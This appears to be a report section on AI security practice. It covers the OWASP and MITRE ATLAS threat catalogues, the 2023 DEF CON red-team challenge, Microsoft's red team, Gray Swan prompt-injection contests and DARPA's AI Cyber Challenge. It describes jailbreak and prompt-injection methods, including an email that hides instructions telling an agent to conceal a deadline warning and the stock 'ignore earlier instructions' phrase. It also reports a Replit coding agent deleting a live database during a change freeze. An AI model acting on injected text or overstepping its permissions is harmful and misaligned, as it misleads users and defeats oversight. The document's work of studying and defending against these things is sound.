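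OWASP has also stretched its categories to cover attacks that use AI as a tool. Claw Times reports that an OWASP review of incidents from early 2026 sorted the breach of Mexican government agencies into both of OWASP's lists, even though the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to find and exploit weaknesses in other systems. The lists help developers secure AI applications, but the agencies needed to secure ordinary computers.

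MITRE's staff acknowledged the matrix's limits from the beginning. Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its AI centre, said in the 2020 interview that it left "plenty of big problems" unaddressed, and Clancy named faked videos and biased algorithms as challenges for later. They wanted to deal with the basic security of machine learning first. This gave security teams something they could use at work, but a team could therefore follow ATLAS closely without ever considering whether its company's model might help somebody attack the public.

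### Systems that misbehave without an attacker

ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it does not easily cover a model that causes harm without an attacker. For instance, it includes the destruction of data through an agent's tools, but as something an attacker causes. The OWASP list also covers harm that no attacker causes, such as when a model produces misinformation or misuses excessive permissions because it misunderstood an ambiguous request.

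The last entry on the agent list, "rogue agents", covers "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", as Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it. Their example is an incident at the software platform Replit, where a coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The entry brings part of the accident framing into a list written by security practitioners. OWASP's usual remedies also apply, because an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whether the cause is an attacker, a mistake or a bad goal.

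Alignment researchers would still find much missing, including an explanation of why training produces a system that conceals things and a way to detect this before anyone gives it access to a database. Limits on permissions provide neither, and they are less reliable if the system looks for ways around them. It might, for example, persuade its supervisor to approve an action, which OWASP lists as a separate risk. Even so, the rogue agents entry gives a security team with no interest in alignment theory a practical reason to plan for an agent that acts against instructions.

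### Adoption and the influence of vendors

Security teams and developers use the catalogues. OpenClaw's developers have drafted a threat model based on ATLAS (OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*), and MISP, a platform organisations use to share information about attacks, includes a set of ATLAS techniques credited to MITRE. In finance, an AI governance framework includes OWASP's list for agents (FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that products from Amazon and Microsoft refer to or incorporate OWASP's guidance on threats to agents.

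The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains both OWASP lists, counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in its first 48 hours and over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures are hard to interpret, because downloading a list takes much less effort than redesigning a product. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommended that companies assess ATLAS, which is weaker than advice to adopt it. The consultancy did think a shared vocabulary could stop teams from overlooking risks or treating them as "a checkbox exercise".

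None of this shows that companies that use the catalogues suffer fewer successful attacks. Researchers in the MITRE programme that Sundar leads examined 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows computers, and warned that matching a rule to an ATT&CK technique does not show how good the rule is. A company could likewise have a rule for every technique in ATLAS and still miss most attacks.

Vendors have helped to write both catalogues, and Zenity is the clearest example. It worked with MITRE on the 2025 agent techniques and says it also contributed to the first update of 2026. Michael Bargury, its chief technology officer, was on the board that reviewed OWASP's agent list. When excessive agency rose to third place on OWASP's older list, Bargury, whose company sells products for that problem, said the change showed companies "where to start". Wilson also works for a security vendor. The OWASP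 project has corporate sponsors and publishes a directory of AI security products.

A vendor has a reason to propose attacks that its product can stop, and may not notice risks that no product addresses. It may also see new attacks first, because its customers are the targets. The incident data provide a partial check on vendors' proposals. They supported ranking excessive agency higher, so Zenity's commercial interest does not by itself discredit that change. They gave much less support to ranking prompt injection first, which many companies also sell tools to prevent.

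The maintainers answer concerns about bias by pointing to their procedures. Clancy argued in 2020 that companies would share details of real attacks only with a neutral organisation, and offered MITRE for that role. In February 2026, MITRE set up an independent advisory council to protect the integrity of ATT&CK, but the announcement did not cover ATLAS (MITRE 2026). For its agent list, OWASP used outside expert reviewers, including people from the Alan Turing Institute, the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, where Anderson now worked. Wilson presents the incident data as a test of the community's judgement.

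In November 2026, NIST released its own draft classification of attacks on AI agents. NIST (2026) groups attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when they occur in a system's life. Anyone can comment on the draft until 18 December. NIST sells no security products, so its final version will give practitioners something to compare with the entries that vendors helped write.

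## Red-teaming and the 2023 DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, 2,244 people at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make language models from eight companies fail. The organisers called this red-teaming, a practice that the 2018 Malicious Use of AI report had urged AI developers to adopt. But participants attacked the models by chatting with them, and many of the failures they looked for, such as arithmetic errors and stereotypes, had little to do with security.

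The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when a red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Computer security then adopted the term, changing its meaning to a group that imitates an attacker. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

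### How the hackers won over the companies

Sven Cattell founded the AI Village, DEF CON's area for machine learning. At the 2022 convention, Cattell set up a demonstration of AI image generators, which visitors enjoyed breaking. One visitor asked for pictures of "good nurses" and got sexual images. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell calls this kind of failure, a harmful answer to an innocent request, the biggest risk of generative AI. Cattell also hoped a larger event would draw hackers into the field, because few people who knew security also knew machine learning.

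The companies were reluctant to take part. After ChatGPT's release, people had publicised its failures without warning OpenAI first, and the companies' lawyers and press officers expected the same from the AI Village. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the exercise. Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider access to AI, revived the plan with a trial run in March at the SXSW festival in Texas, where the organisers met staff from the White House science office. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, led the design of the challenges.

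With the White House involved, senior executives at the companies agreed to take part. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) lists Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Cohere and Meta joined later. All of these companies supplied models except Microsoft, which helped in other ways. The data company Scale AI built the testing platform.

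According to SC Media, the White House said the exercise would inform researchers and the public and help companies fix the problems people found. The exercise also fit the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public. Alan Mislove of the White House science office, which helped design the event, argued in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that outside red teams could find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as security flaws. The policy interest that had rescued the event therefore also broadened the range of problems testers looked for.

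### Fifty minutes at a laptop

Cattell's model for the event was DEF CON's medical device lab, where hackers look for any flaw in a device and report it privately to the manufacturer. But the AI Village chose a more structured format, capture the flag, in which organisers set problems and award points for solving them. The format suited a crowd of mixed ability, including 220 students SeedAI had flown in.

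Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The platform hid the models' names. A few challenges resembled ordinary hacking, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or persuading a model playing a company's system administrator to grant administrator rights. In others, participants tried to make a model get a sum wrong, describe a mountain range that doesn't exist, defend child marriage or explain how to spy on someone.

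Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading. A panel of independent judges awarded points for accepted submissions, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Grading was harder than in most hacking contests, where judges can simply check whether a stolen password works. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, Cattell lacked the cultural background to grade several submissions and concluded that final grades needed more than one judge.

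### What participants got the models to do

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were successful. That is a success rate of 42.3%, but the slides give 45.39% without explaining the difference. There were about 15 successes for every 100 conversations. The table combines the slides' figures with success rates that ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* took from the organisers' 2024 report.

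| Challenge | Conversations | Share of submissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Make it describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Extract a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Gain administrator rights | 1,378 | More than half |
| Make it misstate US law | 435 | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects in favour of a minority | 191 | 40% |
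| Make it call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Make it excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

People submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the percentages show how often the graders agreed with them, not how often the models failed. In the first row, the graders agreed with about three-quarters of the claims that a model had got a sum wrong.

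The most reliable method was to ask a question that contained a false assumption. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one participant asked how its position as the world's biggest affected the economy, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a familiar trick from hacking forums, failed all 580 times that people tried it. The organisers' summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and story-writing among the successful strategies, though ITPro Today reports that well-known versions of role play mostly failed.

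The summary also points out that people chatting with a language model naturally give personal details and sound sure of themselves, much as a hacker does to persuade a receptionist. Users can therefore lead a model into an error by accident. This was probably the most useful finding, because a red team that imitates only criminals would be unlikely to look for it.

The results cannot show which company's model was safest, because the released data does not identify the vendors and the systems were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters.

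### Comparison with software red-teaming

The table compares the exercise with a red team that tests a hospital's patient portal.

| | Red team at the hospital | DEF CON exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out what a real attack would achieve and which defences would stop it | Collect examples of bad answers, and teach more people to test models |
| Attacker | A particular adversary, such as a ransomware gang | Anyone, including a user who means no harm |
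| Scope | Software, staff and procedures, as agreed in writing | A model's answers in a chat window |
| What counts as a finding | A repeatable route to something the attacker wants | A conversation that a judge accepts as a failure |
| Can anyone patch it? | Usually. A programmer closes the route and the testers try it again | Seldom completely. More training may stop one wording and miss the next |

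The two challenges that most resembled hacking are partial exceptions to the last row. A company can protect a credit card number by never giving it to the model, and can have ordinary software decide who becomes an administrator. There is no similar remedy for a chatbot that accepts false premises, because the chatbot is meant to answer questions.

Microsoft's AI red team, which handles both kinds of flaw, described the difference in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). In one test, the team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component. An attacker could upload a crafted video file that made the service access the company's internal network. The service's developers fixed the problem by updating the component and isolating it.

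A software flaw is usually easy to reproduce, explain and rate for severity, but much less is certain when a prompt produces an answer that seems harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues list three unknowns: how often the same prompt will produce such an answer again, since a model's answers vary; why it worked, and so which other prompts would work; and whether the answer is harmful at all, which may depend on a detailed policy.

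### The executive order's definition

Two months after DEF CON, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023), which officially defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, dedicated teams "most often" do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour, limitations and the risk of misuse.

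This fits the DEF CON exercise better than it fits the hospital test. Security policy specialists Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* that the definition is not limited to security and does not strictly require an adversary. Geiger had been a judge at DEF CON and supported testing for bias, but the two warned against conflating red-teaming with bug bounties, automated scans and other tests that work differently.

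The breadth mattered because the order also required companies that built the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. A company that asked twenty contractors to provoke a chatbot for an afternoon could say it had red-teamed its product, and so could a company that paid specialists to spend six months trying to steal patient records through an AI agent. The order directed NIST to write guidelines, which could have made companies' tests more consistent.

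Geiger and Chopra also found that the order did not address independent testers. US law gives some protection to people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it was unclear whether this covered people who test a chatbot for discrimination without the company's permission.

Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His June 2026 order asks companies to let the government examine some models before release, but the review is voluntary and focuses on what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Broader testing continues in Singapore, which held the second edition of its multilingual red-teaming challenge in 2026, according to IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator.

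### The charge of security theatre

AI companies were already red-teaming models before release when the order appeared. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises: DEF CON and company tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They found that the testers were invited experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, or other language models. Some expert teams worked for six or seven months, while members of a crowd had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and tended to return to whatever was easiest to break.

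The DEF CON figures support that last point. The platform offered the challenges in random order, but participants held twelve times as many conversations about the credit card as about overcorrection.

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harm people dispute, such as hate speech or bomb-making advice that is already in libraries, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaking private data. The hypothetical attackers also varied. Some could only type prompts, while others could tamper with the training data, so a model that passes one of these tests may never have been given the others.

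Feffer and colleagues' main criticism is that using red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. All six exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The testers published examples of their findings for only half of the exercises, and outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. When researchers got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, they told OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after the paper came out. Feffer and colleagues called this a rare exception, since most of the weaknesses researchers reported had persisted.

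The finding about releases is weaker than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports, and a company that shelved a model after a bad test would have little reason to announce it. They acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also credit red-teaming with finding, in every case, harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their remedy is a list of questions for testers, including who the imagined attacker is, how much risk is acceptable and who must fix what the team finds.

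The AI Village came to share some of these doubts. In 2024 it asked participants for written flaw reports instead of the single examples collected at the first event. It began its announcement for the 2025 convention with the words "AI red teaming is broken" and admitted that the findings had been in formats vendors could hardly use at scale.

### Microsoft's practice

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and in 2020 hired Hyrum Anderson, formerly of Endgame, to lead it. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. At first it looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine learning models. After ChatGPT's release, it spent more of its time on harmful content.

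Bullwinkel and colleagues answer several of Feffer's questions. For each test, their team records the system, the person it is imitating, the methods, the weakness and the resulting harm, and matches the methods to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. The team starts from possible harms when choosing what to test, so a model that summarises patient records needs different tests from the same model in a creative writing tool.

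Sometimes the imagined person is a criminal. In one test, the team jailbroke a model and connected it to speech software to build a system that could carry on a scam conversation aloud. In other tests, the person means no harm. The team has posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and has asked an image generator for a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either one's gender, to see whom it drew in each role. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. On this view, the DEF CON organisers were right to look beyond attackers, even though doing so stretched the term "red-teaming".

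They also argue that the work of securing AI systems is never finished. They think a realistic aim is to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, through repeated rounds of testing and repair. They found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, which suggests that attacks still take little effort.

Their account is good evidence that a company can red-team AI with a clear threat model, but weaker evidence that the work makes products safer, because the red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. Only one of the five case studies, about the video service, describes a completed repair. Microsoft does not say how many flaws the team found, how many were fixed or whether any release was delayed, details that Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to publish.

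### Competitions to attack AI agents

Later public contests produced more data. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly in every kind of task. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant to these attacks.

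Participants could attack an agent directly in conversation or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a web page or a log file. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and hidden instructions in 27.1%. The overall success rate per attempt was lower, at 3.4%, because one session could contain many attempts.

A follow-up contest focused on hidden instructions and also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing message contains instructions to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal reply and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants. Success rates for the 13 models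 ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If attempts were independent, even at the lowest rate, 0.5%, an attacker who made 139 of them would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, eight attempts would give about the same chance. Real attackers would usually succeed less often, because contest participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the contest.

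The platform gave the models random names, so participants did not know whose model they were attacking. This makes bias in the 2026 paper's ranking less of a concern, even though employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper.

These contests are closer to software red-teaming than the DEF CON exercise was. The attacker has a definite aim, and in most scenarios a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action, so less depends on a judge's opinion. Gray Swan also gave each partner company the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government institutes the full data. Repair is still the weak point. In the 2026 contest, participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked.

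## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. University groups, security firms and competitive hackers built AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software without human help, whereas the people in Gray Swan's contests attacked AI systems. The entrants learned to use language models through the competition, but the work they have published since is about defending software, and little of it deals with AI risk.

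### The all-machine contest of 2016

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, according to DARPA's *CGC*. Each finalist's machine had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch them on its own computers and exploit them on its opponents'. The game ran for 96 rounds. *Communications of the ACM* put the budget at $55 million.

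The Pittsburgh firm ForAllSecure won $2 million with a system called Mayhem. The organisers of DEF CON's hacking contest then invited Mayhem to compete against people. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, said that any result better than last place would be shocking, and Mayhem did poorly.

DARPA (2016) justified the expense by citing Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years and left about half a million secure web servers vulnerable to data theft. But the contest machines analysed only small programs that DARPA had commissioned for a simplified computer system.

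Their main tools were fuzzing and symbolic execution. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown in an equation and solves for a value that takes the program down a chosen path. Neither method requires knowing what the program is for. A language model can read the source code, work out what kind of file the program expects and write a repair that fits the surrounding code. With language models available, DARPA could have the new teams work on real programs written in C and Java.

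### Prizes and support from AI companies

DARPA chose open-source software because banks, public utilities and hospitals depend on it. A single flaw in a popular component can therefore expose thousands of organisations. The US health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The final included software that health care relies on.

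The prizes totaled $29.5 million. Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security firm that competed, reported that seven companies would each receive $1 million to build a system. Seven finalists later won $2 million each, and the top three in the final shared another $8.5 million.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credit to use their models during development, and Microsoft provided cloud computing. For the scored final, each team could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on computing. Anthropic's usual limits on how fast a customer may query its models were too low for this, so the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase, according to the winners' report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

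### How a system finds and repairs a flaw

Suppose a hospital uses an open-source program to display scans. Each file gives the length of the patient's name, followed by the name itself. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name but trusts whatever length the file states. A file with a 500-byte name will therefore overwrite the neighbouring memory, which an attacker might use to take over the computer. A competition system would deal with this in five steps:

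1. It reads the code, starting from a harness, which is a small program that feeds test files to one part of the software. A language model may mark the line that copies the name as suspicious.
2. It generates test inputs. A fuzzer alters sample scans at random and keeps the versions that reach new parts of the code. Meanwhile, a language model might write a short script that produces a scan with an overlong name.
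3. It confirms a crash. The system runs the program with a sanitizer, a tool that halts it as soon as it touches memory it should leave alone. The file that causes this is a "proof of vulnerability".
4. It writes a patch. The language model receives the code and the crash report, and might add a line that rejects any name longer than 64 bytes.
5. It checks the patch by rebuilding the program, opening the bad file again and running the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model sees the error and tries again.

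All seven finalists worked roughly like this, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the final. The rules prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025), so nobody could step in when something went wrong.

The second step shows why teams combined the two kinds of tool. If a program ignores every file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code, a fuzzer guessing at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (2³²) chance of getting it right on each try. At a thousand tries a second, it would need about 50 days on average. A model that has read the code can write the four bytes directly. In practice, fuzzers avoid much of this problem by starting from valid sample files, but compressed or encoded data still often blocks them. However, a fuzzer costs little to run and will try strange inputs that a model would never generate.

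### Atlantis, RoboDuck and the other designs

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) described the finalists as divided over whether AI should replace older tools or supplement them. Team Atlanta, which won, used AI to supplement older tools and combined many techniques. Its system, Atlantis, had one bug-finding module for C, one for Java and one for both. The C module ran three well-known fuzzers side by side and shared useful inputs among them, while language models wrote new inputs and programs for generating more. Eight patching agents with different methods worked on each crash, and Atlantis stopped as soon as one of them produced a patch that passed the tests. The team also trained its own model to find the code a patch would need.

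Kim and colleagues could trace most of their results to particular modules. The module that handled both languages, which relied most on language models, produced 84 of the 118 crashes that passed the organisers' automatic checks. Even so, one of Team Atlanta's lessons was that "AI alone isn't enough", because the older tools had needed a lot of engineering before they worked on large programs.

Theori, a US and South Korean security company, relied more heavily on language models. Its system, RoboDuck, used them and a conventional code analyser to list suspected bugs. One agent discarded the unlikely ones, and others tried to write inputs that would trigger the rest, using a debugger to see how far each input got. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, but Theori (2025) said it was the only entry with a full pipeline for proving flaws without them. RoboDuck earned more points than any other system for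 proving flaws in Java programs.

The fourth-placed team, mostly from Texas A&M University, was far smaller than Team Atlanta. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14. Its system consisted largely of 23 strategies for prompting language models, with ordinary fuzzers running alongside, and AI wrote more than 90% of the code.

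BugBuster, from the university team 42-b3yond-6ug, used language models least to find bugs. It relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models mainly to write starting inputs. The team spent only $1,100 on language models during the final, but BugBuster found 41 flaws, two fewer than Atlantis. This suggests that good fuzzing could still find most of the flaws the organisers had planted. For patching, however, all seven teams used language models.

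### Scoring

A proof of vulnerability earned one to two points and a correct patch three to six, with full points for an immediate submission and half for one at the deadline. Systems could also earn up to one point by judging whether another tool's bug report was correct. They could earn up to seven points by bundling a proof with the patch for that vulnerability, but could lose as many if the match was wrong. The organisers chose these weights to reflect how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

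The score for each challenge was

A × (V + P + S + B),

where V, P, S and B are the points for proofs, patches, bug reports and bundles, and A is a multiplier for accuracy. If 90% of a system's submissions were correct, it lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6% of its points, and at 40% it lost 13%. These figures fit A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. A team could therefore afford some speculative patches, but not a flood of them.

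Theori submitted 63 patches, of which 20 were correct. Accuracy penalties reduced its score by 16.3 points, and it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without any penalties, it would have come second and won another $1.5 million.

### Results in 2024 and 2025

Forty-two teams entered, and the semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. The organisers planted flaws in five well-known open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems together found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. It later gave these figures as 37% and 25% of the total. The systems also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite.

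In the final, which ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems patched about 80% of the 54 they identified. DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws and later corrected it.

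The table combines the final ranking with figures from Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. The flaws found include real ones.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches / submitted | Computing | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 / 37 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 / 24 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 / 63 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
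| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 / 60 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 / 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 / 4 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 / 3 | $7,100 | $600 |

Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The teams' scores were not proportional to their spending on models. Trail of Bits used only cheaper models without extended reasoning and paid about $181 a point, compared with about $263 for Team Atlanta.

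In addition to the planted flaws, the systems found 18 zero-days by DARPA's count. The software's developers had found and fixed one of these around the same time. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. By either count, the systems found far more real flaws than the one found in the semifinal.

DARPA also gave an average cost of about $152 per task and contrasted it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, report verdict or bundle, so a single flaw could count as several tasks. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each flaw it found, excluding salaries. That is still modest for a serious flaw in a widely used program, though many of these flaws were easier to find than those that earn large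 bounties.

### What the planted flaws can show

Because the organisers planted the 63 flaws themselves, they know that nine were not found by any team. No one knows what share of the real flaws in those programs the teams found. The planted flaws were also new, so the answers were less likely to be in a language model's training data.

But how hard planted flaws are to find depends on who plants them. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, without any language model, for up to six hours per harness. The fuzzers triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java. A few flaws were artificial back doors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", and a patcher only had to delete them. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, the systems had to search only a recent change to the code, not the whole program. The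 organisers also supplied the harnesses and didn't score the five challenges that lacked one. A score of 86% therefore doesn't mean that such a system would find 86% of the flaws in a hospital's software.

The same experiment gives the best evidence of what language models added. Competition systems found 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzers had missed. Fifteen of these were in recent changes, which narrowed where the model had to search. Many of the 22 could be reached only with input that matched certain text patterns, was compressed or followed a complicated file format. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this gain to language models, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways.

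The ranking is weaker evidence of which design was best. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and compiling its test programs took about a terabyte of disk space. The disk use probably explains why the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through the week. Lacrosse's main scheduler ran out of memory, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard methods could have finished in the top three. They are not independent, since they include organisers and members of three teams, including the winners, but they had access to the competition's full records.

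### General-purpose models on the same flaws

Because the flaws and their correct repairs are known, researchers can use them to test newer AI. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashes to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running a model from early 2025, and it correctly repaired 33 of the 63. Team Atlanta repeated the test in February 2026 with ten combinations of newer models and agents, none of them adapted to the task. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026) reports that the best combination repaired about 45 and the weakest about 36.

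The seven competition systems had together patched 43 planted flaws. The comparison favours the coding agents, because the researchers gave each one an input that already caused the crash, while the competition systems had to find their own. But it shows how quickly ordinary products caught up at patching, which had earned the most points in the competition. Companies have released stronger models since February 2026, and Zhang and colleagues also point to a jump in bug-finding, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That jump led companies to restrict access to some models.

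Specialised systems can still improve results. *Prism* (2026), which coordinates several teams of agents, fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the competition, at least 27 percentage points more than the alternatives its developers tested.

Checking patches has not become cheaper at the same rate. Claude Code's attempts cost $119.53 in model fees, but two experts then needed a person-week to review the patches. Automatic tests are not enough, because some wrong patches pass them. If an agent enlarged the scan program's space for the name from 64 bytes to 1,024, for example, the 500-byte file would no longer cause a crash, but a 2,000-byte name would. Even with the best combination in Team Atlanta's test, about one in five of the patches that passed was faulty. Most often, the faulty patches stopped the crash but changed how the program behaved. Having another agent choose among patches from three different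 agents improved the results, so part of the review can be automated.

### Whether anyone used the systems

Every finalist had to release its system as open-source software, and four did so on the day DARPA announced the winners. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the competition's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage, so a volunteer who maintains a small program could not have run it.

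Chin and colleagues, from the winning team's research group, adapted the bug-finding parts of Atlantis to run on a single machine. The adapted version found ten new bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects, using a day of computing and up to $50 of model use for each project. By the time they published, developers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth. Trail of Bits also rebuilt its system, Buttercup, for individual users.

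DARPA and ARPA-H had expected that release alone might not be enough. They set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show they had used their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025).

The competition chose a neglected problem. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research and incidents up to August 2025 and found that attackers already used AI widely, but that it had no measurable effect on developing and installing fixes. Experts surveyed for the paper expected AI to favour attackers over the next two years and that advantage to disappear almost entirely within ten. Only 34 people completed the survey, so the forecast is a rough guide at best.

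### Who entered, and what they did afterwards

Most of the finalists already found and fixed software vulnerabilities for a living. Three teams came from universities and three from companies. Team Atlanta combined researchers from Georgia Tech and two South Korean universities with engineers from Samsung. Shellphish had come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge nine years earlier. Theori's hackers belonged to a team that had just won DEF CON's contest for the third year in a row, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024).

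Andrew Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, said that members of this community had moved "from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". Carney had reason to present the competition as a success, but the teams' later work supports his claim. Theori announced Xint Code, a commercial product for finding flaws, in December 2025. The Texas A&M group's system has a successor, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), and *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests how well language models find bugs when nobody tells them where to look. Several members of Team Atlanta now list Microsoft as an employer alongside or instead of Georgia Tech.

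All of this work uses AI to secure software. The competition did not ask entrants to consider whether a model was safe to release, or what a system might do if it pursued unintended goals. It recruited people to build with AI, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser had looked for people who worried about AI and would learn security. Some entrants may since have moved into AI risk, but there is no sign of it in the projects they have announced.

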